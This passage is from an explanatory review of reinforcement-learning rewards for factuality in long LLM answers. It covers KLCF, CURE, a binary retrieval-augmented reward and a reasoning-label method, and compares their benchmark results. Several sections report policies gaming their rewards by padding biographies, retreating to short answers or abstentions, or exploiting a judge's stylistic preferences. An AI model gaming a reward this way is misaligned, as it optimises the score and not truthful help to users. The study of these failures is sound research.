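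One of their examples shows why that matters. Before training, the model's account of Bellevue Hospital in New York named a false founder and gave the number of emergency visits a year. The trained model left out both and said, less precisely, that the emergency department is one of the busiest in the city. But the researchers also credit the trained model with recalling that insulin coma therapy was first used at Bellevue. This appears to be a mistake, because the psychiatrist Manfred Sakel developed that treatment in Berlin and Vienna.

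### A checklist built before training

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, avoid searching during training altogether. Their method, KLCF, prepares two resources beforehand:

1. The base model, which is the policy before any of this training, answers each question eight times.
2. A smaller model extracts the claims from all eight answers.
3. A verifier compares each claim with a copy of Wikipedia from July 2025 and labels it as supported, refuted or lacking enough information.
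4. The supported claims, without duplicates and minor details, become the question's checklist. It has about 11 items on average.
5. The supported and refuted claims together become training data for a truthfulness model, which learns to estimate whether a claim is true without seeing any documents.

During training, another model compares the response with the checklist and counts the items that the response states correctly ($n_c$), contradicts ($n_x$) or leaves out ($n_m$). The truthfulness model gives every claim in the response a score between 0 and 1. In the best version, the factual part of the reward is

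$$\frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{n_c}{n_c+n_x+n_m} + \frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{n_c}{n_c+n_x} + \frac{1}{2}\,\bar{s}$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the average truthfulness score. Suppose a checklist for George Eliot has ten items, and a biography gets six right, contradicts one and leaves out three. If its average truthfulness score is 0.8, the reward is $0.15 + 0.21 + 0.40 = 0.76$. Smaller terms cover format, length and general quality.

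The next table shows what each part contributes when the policy is Qwen2.5-14B. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by a target (64 for LongFact and 32 for LongWiki), capped at 1.

| Reward | LongFact precision | LongFact recall | LongWiki precision | LongWiki recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.685 | 0.614 | 0.435 | 0.661 |
| FActScore | 0.690 | 0.634 | 0.473 | 0.532 |
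| Checklist only | 0.672 | 0.729 | 0.424 | 0.678 |
| Truthfulness model only | 0.793 | 0.633 | 0.724 | 0.369 |
| Both | 0.704 | 0.776 | 0.552 | 0.681 |

With the checklist alone, the policy covered more facts but made slightly more errors. With the truthfulness model alone, it became much more precise, but on LongWiki it gave little more than half as many supported claims. Using both improved all four figures, although precision on LongFact rose by only 1.9 points.

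A simpler reward, which adds the number of claims to FActScore, may do nearly as well as KLCF. When the researchers tested both rewards on a model that had already had supervised training, the $F_1$ scores for KLCF and the simpler reward were 0.692 and 0.685 on LongFact, 0.651 and 0.610 on LongWiki, and 0.242 and 0.247 on Factory.

The main advantage of KLCF is speed. It computes the rewards for each training step in 127 seconds, compared with 1,056 seconds for FActScore on the same hardware. Preparing the checklists and models takes about 20 hours, but the faster reward computation saves that much time in fewer than 80 steps. The gain over a well-engineered live check is smaller. When Li, Wang and colleagues ran the methods in parallel, VeriScore took 10.9 seconds per response and KLCF took 2.0.

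The drawback of this speed is that the policy can't learn new facts from the checklist, which contains only facts that the base model stated at least once in eight attempts. If none of the eight biographies mentions that Eliot translated works of German philosophy, the policy gets no credit from the checklist for mentioning it. Li, Wang and colleagues intend this, because they want the policy to express what the base model has already learned instead of guessing at other facts. But a question about an obscure person may have a very short checklist, which a very short answer can satisfy.

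Claims outside the checklist depend on the truthfulness model, which judges from memory. Training it on verdicts from Wikipedia corrects some of the base model's misconceptions, but it is only 82% to 83% accurate on a test in which half of the claims are false. In a response where 90% of the claims are true, a model that misjudges 17% of the true claims and 17% of the false ones would reject about 15 true claims for every 8 false ones. The model's knowledge is also fixed at training, while a live search can find recently corrected pages.

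### A confidence for each claim

The rewards described so far treat a guess the same as a claim the policy is sure of. Damani and colleagues had a policy state one confidence for a short answer, but a single percentage is not very informative for a biography in which the policy is sure of the pen name and guessed the year of birth. In *Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026), the policy lists its claims and states a confidence for each. A program can then remove every claim below a chosen threshold, and the model writes the final answer from the remaining claims and includes their percentages.

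Their method, CURE, trains confidence and accuracy separately. After two stages that teach the format, they take a response, check its claims with VeriScore and have a larger model correct the stated confidences without changing the claims. DPO then trains the policy to prefer the corrected version. Since the two versions contain the same claims, the policy can learn only from the difference in confidence. In the last stage, GRPO trains accuracy with the reward

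$$R = \sum_{k=1}^{N} (z_k - \epsilon)$$

where $z_k$ is 1 if claim $k$ is correct and 0 otherwise, and $\epsilon$ is 0.6. The update skips the words and numbers that express confidence, so that it doesn't disturb them.

A correct claim adds 0.4 to the score and an incorrect one subtracts 0.6, so adding a claim raises the expected score if the claim is more than 60% likely to be right. This applies the earlier arithmetic of guessing and abstaining to each claim, with penalty $L = 1.5$. The response with 9 correct claims out of 9 scores 3.6, and the one with 18 out of 20 scores 6.0. Unlike an average, the sum rewards the longer response without a separate term for detail. It could also reward padding, so Liu and Wang give −1 to any response that an automated judge finds insufficiently relevant.

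The first attempt trained confidence and accuracy together by adding the Brier score to the GRPO reward. About 95% of the stated confidences then rose above 0.9. As more claims became correct, high confidence was usually the right choice, and the differences in reward between responses depended mainly on which claims they contained. Training confidence and accuracy separately reached about the same accuracy on FactBench (84.4%, compared with 83.9% for joint training). Given one correct and one incorrect claim, the separately trained policy assigned higher confidence to the correct one 67% of the time, compared with 62% after joint training. That is still not far above the 50% expected by chance, so a confidence threshold will remove many true claims along with the false ones.

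Liu and Wang report much higher accuracy for CURE than for the Meta model: 90.2% compared with 79.4% on LongFact, and 65.9% compared with 47.1% on biographies. But these scores aren't directly comparable, because they copied the Meta figures from the earlier study. Both groups started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which scored 45.7% on biographies in Liu and Wang's evaluation and 25.9% in Meta's. Relative to the starting model's score in each study, CURE gained 20.2 percentage points on biographies and 15.7 on LongFact, while the Meta model gained 21.2 and 19.4. These results are therefore not evidence that CURE improves accuracy more, though it provides confidences that the Meta method lacks.

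### When the sources are silent or disagree

An unsupported claim isn't necessarily false. Song and colleagues had people compare 320 claims with search results:

| Finding | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| The results support the claim | 55% |
| The results contradict it | 2.8% |
| The results are silent on at least part of it | 40% |
| Some results support part of it and others contradict that part | 2.2% |

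Because the evidence contradicted only 9 of the 144 unsupported claims in this sample, VeriScore merges the last three rows into "unsupported". The "hallucination rate" in studies that use VeriScore is therefore the share of claims that a search failed to confirm. A policy can lower it by choosing better-documented facts as well as by making fewer mistakes.

The choice of sources affects this figure too. *FactAlign* (2024) followed SAFE's procedure but searched Wikipedia instead of Google. Its counts of supported claims correlated with SAFE's at 0.93, and its counts of unsupported claims at 0.82.

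A source's failure to mention a claim is sometimes good evidence that the claim is false. Min and colleagues checked a response that listed *Cleopatra* (1934) among Julia Faye's films. Her Wikipedia page didn't mention the film and the film's page didn't mention her, though such pages usually list notable roles. The same study marked a claim that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had given money to charities as unsupported because his page didn't mention it, but a page could easily omit that even if it were true.

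A reward needs a rule for scoring claims that the documents neither support nor contradict. In the George Eliot biography, the documents support five of the seven claims, contradict one and don't mention whether she wrote in the mornings. Counting that last claim as an error gives a score of 5/7, or 71%. Leaving it out gives 5/6, or 83%, and giving it half credit gives 5.5/7, or 79%.

If claims that the sources neither support nor contradict count as errors, a true but obscure detail lowers the score as much as a false one. The policy then learns to repeat what is easy to find, and its answers about little-known people become thin. Leaving these claims out of the score is riskier, because the policy could fill a biography with private habits and conversations that nobody can check, without being penalized. Giving them half credit reduces both problems but still rewards invention when a response's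 precision is below 50%, since each uncheckable claim then raises the average.

KLCF leaves such claims out of its checklists and the truthfulness model's training data. For the 14-billion-parameter model, about 17% of extracted claims were of this kind, while Wikipedia refuted 4%. The truthfulness model still has to score similar claims during reinforcement learning, without having seen labelled examples of them. In CURE, the model that corrects the confidences is meant to assign about 0.5 when the evidence is inconclusive. If the final answer displays that number, users can decide whether to see the claim, which seems more honest than a fixed reward or penalty.

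Claims are also hard to check when sources disagree. FActScore assumes that its knowledge source contains no conflicts, which is roughly true of Wikipedia biographies but not of the web. VeriScore marks a claim as unsupported if one search result confirms it and another contradicts it. For example, reputable sites give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve. VeriScore would mark either date as unsupported, so the policy does best to leave the date out. The most useful answer would state that the sources disagree, but possibly no page states this. A judge would then have to compare the results with each other, whereas VeriScore's judge looks for results that support the claim.

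## Giving a long answer a single pass or fail

Checking an answer claim by claim requires a search and a verdict for every claim, then a rule for combining the verdicts. Chen and colleagues instead give the whole answer a single verdict, a method they call the binary retrieval-augmented reward.

### One verdict for the whole answer

The reward works like this:

1. Before training, a program searches Google for each prompt, using a stored answer to that prompt as the query, and saves up to ten web pages. The researchers discard prompts with fewer than three pages.
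2. During training, the policy writes a response, and a keyword search picks the eight passages in the saved pages that best match it.
3. The language model Qwen3-32B reads the prompt, the response and the passages, and looks for contradictions.
4. The reward is 1 if the judge finds none and 0 if it finds any.

Under its instructions, the judge accepts information that doesn't appear in the passages, as long as nothing contradicts it. Omissions don't count as errors either, so an answer of "I don't know" also earns 1.

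Suppose a GRPO group contains four responses, one of which is the George Eliot biography with the wrong birth year and the unconfirmed claim about her mornings. The table compares the binary reward with plain factual precision.

| Response | Binary reward | Advantage | Precision | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original biography | 0 | −1.73 | 71% | −1.35 |
| The same, with the year corrected to 1819 | 1 | +0.58 | 86% | +0.06 |
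| The same, with the year left out | 1 | +0.58 | 83% | −0.18 |
| "George Eliot was an English novelist." | 1 | +0.58 | 100% | +1.47 |

The binary reward gives the same score whether the answer corrects the year or drops it, and it doesn't penalize the claim about her mornings. With plain precision as the reward, almost all of the reinforcement goes to the one-sentence answer.

Saving the pages in advance avoids live searches during training, and judging the whole response in one pass saves more time. Chen and colleagues process responses two to four times as fast as with VeriScore, the claim-by-claim method. But the judge has less evidence to work with, about 4,000 tokens of passages for the whole response, while their version of VeriScore retrieves about 1,000 tokens for each claim. The saved pages also tend to cover the same things as the stored answer. If the policy makes a false claim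 about something else, the passages may well not mention it, and the claim passes.

### Why short answers pass more often

If one wrong claim fails the whole answer, each extra claim makes failure more likely. Suppose each claim is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, and the judge catches every error. An answer with 5 claims then has a 77% chance of passing ($0.95^5$), and an answer with 20 claims has a 36% chance ($0.95^{20}$).

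Suppose a group contains four short answers and four long ones. On average, about three of the short answers and one of the long ones pass. With four passes in eight, each pass gets an advantage of +1 and each failure −1, so the short answers average +0.5 and the long ones −0.5. The update therefore makes short answers more likely, even though length is not a term in the reward.

The rule about silent documents weakens this pressure. Song and colleagues compared claims with search results, which supported 55% of the claims and contradicted only 2.8%. At those rates, 57% of 20-claim answers would pass under the rule, but only about six in a million would pass if every claim needed support. Nearly every group of answers would then receive only zeros, and the policy would learn nothing from it. *SEVA* (2026), which trains a model to verify claims, calls this "advantage collapse" and predicts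 it for any output with several required parts that the model can't reliably get right all at once.

Real errors cluster in answers on obscure subjects, so a stricter rule is somewhat more workable than that calculation suggests. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a rule that gave a response a reward of 1 only if a judge found no unsupported or contradictory sentence in it. About a fifth of responses met this standard before training. They also measured how many key points each response covered, using checklists that language models had written for each question. Their alternative reward gives 50% of the weight to the strict verdict, 40% to the checklist and 10% to a comparison with the original model's answer.

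| Model and reward | Responses with no unsupported sentence | Checklist coverage | Claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 21.4% | 0.459 | 16.0 |
| Strict verdict only | 41.2% | 0.334 | 11.7 |
| Verdict, checklist and comparison | 27.3% | 0.499 | 24.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, before training | 20.6% | 0.364 | 19.4 |
| Strict verdict only | 51.2% | 0.163 | 8.6 |
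| Verdict, checklist and comparison | 38.2% | 0.461 | 17.8 |

When trained on the strict verdict alone, both models made fewer unsupported statements, partly because they left out information the question asked for. In early runs with the DeepSeek model, responses became much shorter within a few training steps, and Wang and colleagues had to add a fixed penalty for answers too short to judge.

### What the KL penalty preserves

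Chen and colleagues' reward has the same weakness in principle. On a short question, a right answer and "I don't know" both earn 1, so the confidence threshold for answering is 100%, and a policy optimized only for this reward would never gain by risking an answer. The incentive to answer comes from the KL penalty, which pulls the policy towards the reference model.

For the objective that Chen and colleagues use, the ideal policy has a known form:

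$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

All passing responses have the same reward, so the exponential multiplies their probabilities by the same factor and keeps them in the same proportions as in the reference model. With $\beta = 0.001$, the factor is $e^{1000}$, so failing responses practically disappear.

Suppose the reference model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, answers wrongly 38% of the time, and abstains 2% of the time. The ideal policy drops the wrong answers and keeps the other two in proportion, so it answers correctly 97% of the time and abstains 3% of the time. On a harder question, the reference model might answer correctly 1% of the time, answer wrongly 94% of the time, and abstain 5% of the time. The ideal policy would then abstain 83% of the time. It mostly answers questions the reference model usually gets right and mostly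 abstains on the rest, without anyone choosing a confidence threshold.

Actual training only approximates this. An abstention always passes and an attempt sometimes fails, so the updates keep favouring abstention, and only the penalty counteracts this. The updates favour short biographies in the same way. When Chen and colleagues varied $\beta$, 0.001 led to brief, uninformative responses that scored worse for general quality, while 0.003 prevented this. That test was presumably on Qwen3-4B, because they used 0.001 for Qwen3-8B's main run without such a loss. The right penalty strength evidently depends on the model.

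With a suitable penalty, the policy became more selective. On a test that asks for biographies, the average number of claims per response fell from 30.0 to 13.6. Correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, while incorrect claims fell from about 21 to 5. Removing claims at random to reach the same total would have left about four correct ones.

### Results on two models

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B with GRPO on factual prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models. For comparison, they trained the same models in four other ways: supervised training on the most precise of eight responses, DPO on pairs that differed in precision, GRPO with a language model's rating of general quality as the reward, and GRPO with VeriScore as the reward.

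The first four columns give hallucination rates, so lower is better. For long answers, the rate is the share of claims that documents don't support. For PopQA and GPQA, it is the share of wrong answers when the model may abstain. WildHallucinations contains questions about people, places and other subjects, many of them rare. AlpacaEval uses a language model to judge the general quality of responses, and the last column averages it with nine other tests of instruction-following, knowledge, reasoning and coding.

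| Model and training | Biography | WildHallucinations | PopQA | GPQA | AlpacaEval | Ten general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, original | 76.2 | 47.6 | 71.2 | 50.0 | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| Supervised | 75.3 | 46.5 | 70.4 | 50.0 | 55.7 | 61.2 |
| DPO | 66.9 | 39.8 | 65.2 | 49.1 | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| Quality rating as reward | 80.4 | 50.3 | 68.8 | 48.0 | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| VeriScore reward | 51.7 | 29.5 | 43.6 | 41.1 | 42.2 | 59.6 |
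| Binary reward | 45.8 | 29.2 | 26.8 | 28.3 | 53.9 | 62.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, original | 81.9 | 50.5 | 82.2 | 55.1 | 41.7 | 58.7 |
| Supervised | 78.9 | 48.7 | 83.8 | 54.7 | 41.2 | 57.4 |
| DPO | 73.4 | 43.9 | 82.6 | 54.5 | 39.6 | 58.1 |
| Quality rating as reward | 82.6 | 53.7 | 80.4 | 54.0 | 42.3 | 56.7 |
| VeriScore reward | 61.1 | 32.6 | 73.0 | 51.3 | 38.4 | 57.5 |
| Binary reward | 46.5 | 28.9 | 46.6 | 37.3 | 43.0 | 58.2 |

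The study reports that Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate in long answers starts at 76.2% on biographies alone, or 61.9% averaged across biographies and WildHallucinations. The method looks better on biographies alone, where the binary reward beats VeriScore by 5.9 points. Its lead is only 0.3 points on WildHallucinations, which brings the average to 3.1.

The abstract's "44.4% and 21.7% fewer incorrect answers" on PopQA and GPQA are differences in percentage points. In relative terms, wrong answers fell by 62% and 43%.

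Most of that drop came from abstaining. The table shows how Qwen3-8B's answers changed. Some of the figures are calculated from the reported error rates, abstention rates and accuracy on attempted questions.

| Test | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, before | 20.4% | 71.2% | 8.4% |
| PopQA, after | 18.0% | 26.8% | 55.2% |
| GPQA, before | 48.8% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| GPQA, after | 44.2% | 28.3% | 27.5% |

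On PopQA, the net drops were 2.4 percentage points in right answers and 44.4 in wrong ones, so only about 5% of the withheld answers would have been right. On GPQA, about 17% would have been. When Chen and colleagues made the model guess every time, its accuracy on both tests was slightly higher than before training, so training hadn't removed its ability to give the right answers it withheld.

The tests of long answers are fairly independent of the reward. They used GPT-4.1 models instead of Qwen3-32B and checked individual claims instead of whole answers. They also counted a claim as wrong if the documents didn't support it, so a policy that had merely learned to make claims nobody could check would have done badly.

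The results on general ability are less independent, because Chen and colleagues reported scores on the same tests they used to decide when to stop training. They stopped if a checkpoint fell more than 10% on any of these tests. They also stopped the VeriScore runs after 1,000 steps, half the usual number, because scores were falling. It is therefore less surprising that general abilities were preserved, but the stopping rule doesn't easily explain a gap as large as the one between 53.9 and 42.2 on AlpacaEval.

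### Does a binary reward resist hacking?

Chen and colleagues argue, with good reason, that the binary reward is hard to exploit because it gives no partial credit. Adding seven true but pointless statements to a biography with five supported claims out of seven raises its precision from 71% to 86%. Under the binary reward, a biography with a wrong year still scores 0 after the same padding, and each added statement is another claim that could fail.

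Their case studies fit this argument. In one, the policy trained with VeriScore gives high-level advice that is hard to fault, while the policy trained with the binary reward gives detailed, structured advice. In another, binary training removes mistakes about Connecticut and Rhode Island from an answer about American states named after royalty, and adds relevant examples. A third shows the weakness of a judge that rates general quality without documents, because correcting a factual error raised the score by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale. The researchers chose these individual examples, so they don't show how common the behaviour is.

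The comparison with VeriScore is also limited because, as Chen and colleagues describe it, their VeriScore reward has no term for relevance, unlike Meta's. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence against rewarding precision alone than against continuous rewards in general.

Other tests in the study show that making the reward binary isn't enough. Turning VeriScore into a pass or fail, by accepting responses in which at least half of the claims had support, still lowered general quality. Rewarding the share of claims without a contradiction also lowered it, because the policy wrote correct but less relevant statements. When the judge that gives the binary verdict scored responses from 0 to 10 instead, the policy exploited the judge's stylistic preferences. Only the single verdict on the whole response avoided these problems, but at a low KL coefficient the policy exploited that too,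 by writing very little.

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) independently tested Meta's continuous reward. They retrained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with five published methods, including Meta's but not the binary reward. Meta's reward rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims in a biography, even with its relevance term, so a model could raise its reward by padding. But 36% of the biographies from the model trained with it contained such claims, compared with up to 46% for models trained with other methods that also wrote long biographies. Removing irrelevant claims lowered the number of supported claims per biography by 1.1 for this model and 1.4 for the untrained model. The model hadn't learned to pad its biographies, at least in a run with a tenth of the published training.

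None of the five methods clearly improved on the untrained model in that study, apart from one small gain and one result that came from one-sentence answers. Amatya and colleagues used lighter training than the original studies, so their results don't refute the published gains, but they do make independent reruns of the binary reward more valuable.

### A second group trains with both rewards

*Only Say What You Know*, a May 2026 study by researchers at Peking University and Microsoft, includes such a rerun. It compares the binary reward and the Meta reward on five models, this time with the Meta reward's terms for detail and relevance included. Each cell gives precision, then recall, averaged over five sets of questions that call for long answers. The last two columns show the study's own method, first alone and then with a further stage for smaller models.

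| Model | Before | Meta reward | Binary reward | Own method | With further stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55.1 / 75.0 | 55.5 / 73.4 | 54.9 / 73.2 | 64.1 / 68.7 | 65.0 / 73.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.2 / 79.4 | 60.3 / 78.0 | 62.7 / 76.2 | 70.8 / 73.1 | 69.7 / 76.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.7 / 79.9 | 64.9 / 81.1 | 63.8 / 80.7 | 72.5 / 78.8 | – |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 56.4 / 63.2 | 54.4 / 73.5 | 54.6 / 74.8 | 65.3 / 69.2 | 64.1 / 72.2 |
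| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.9 / 67.7 | 63.0 / 80.6 | 62.6 / 81.0 | 70.4 / 79.0 | – |

The binary reward has no consistent advantage here. Its combined score of precision and recall is within 0.7 points of the Meta reward's for every model. Neither reward changed the Qwen models much. Both raised the Llama models' recall by 10 points or more and left their precision about the same or slightly lower.

The rerun's results differ most from Chen and colleagues' on biographies. Chen and colleagues report that binary training raised Qwen3-8B's precision from 23.8% to 54.2%, but in the rerun it fell from 30.7% to 29.6%. The two studies checked claims against different documents, and Amatya and colleagues found that switching from web search to Wikipedia can lower precision by about 20 points. That could explain why the precision levels differ, but not why the rerun didn't reproduce the 30-point gain.

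A more likely explanation is that the rerun barely changed the policy. Recall on biographies also stayed almost the same, so there was no sign of the shorter, more selective answers that Chen and colleagues saw. A high KL coefficient or a short run would have this effect, and the description of the rerun doesn't give the coefficient. The rerun therefore suggests that the binary reward's success depends on settings that another group can easily miss, but it doesn't show that the reward fails. The study also didn't report general quality for the two rewards on a test like AlpacaEval, so it doesn't show which is easier to exploit.

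### Marking doubtful reasoning before answering

The method in *Only Say What You Know* doesn't use a reward. It teaches the policy to label its own reasoning as reliable or unreliable, and then to answer from the reliable parts:

1. The model writes its reasoning and an answer to each of 5,000 prompts.
2. VeriScore checks the claims in each reasoning sentence. The sentence gets the label "reliable" if the share of supported claims reaches a threshold, and "unreliable" otherwise. A threshold of 0.4 to 0.5 worked best.
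3. GPT-5 revises the answer so that its facts come only from reliable sentences.
4. Supervised training teaches the model to write the labelled reasoning, followed by the revised answer.

In the additional stage, a smaller model writes its own responses, and training moves its token probabilities towards those of a larger model that has learned the method.

In a sample of 1,000 answers, GPT-5's revisions raised precision from 67.8% to 79.8%. Training then raised precision by 7.5 to 10.6 points, depending on the model. Recall fell for the Qwen models (by 6.4 points for Qwen3-8B), and the further stage reversed part of the drop.

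Both parts of the method seem necessary. The full method raised Qwen3-14B's combined score from 67.5 to 73.1. The score reached only 69.7 when the reasoning had no labels, and 68.0 when the model learned the labels but kept its original answers. The labels also affect what the model writes. Its answers grew longer when the researchers randomly changed "unreliable" labels to "reliable", and shorter when they did the reverse.

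But the comparison with the two rewards is uneven, because this method learned from answers edited by GPT-5, while a reward gives the policy only a number. VeriScore also supplied both the training labels and the final scores. Recall may fail to reflect some lost detail, because it stops rising once a response reaches the expected number of supported claims. The Qwen models' final answers became 56% to 63% shorter, so a response that started well above the expected number could have lost many true claims without lowering its recall.
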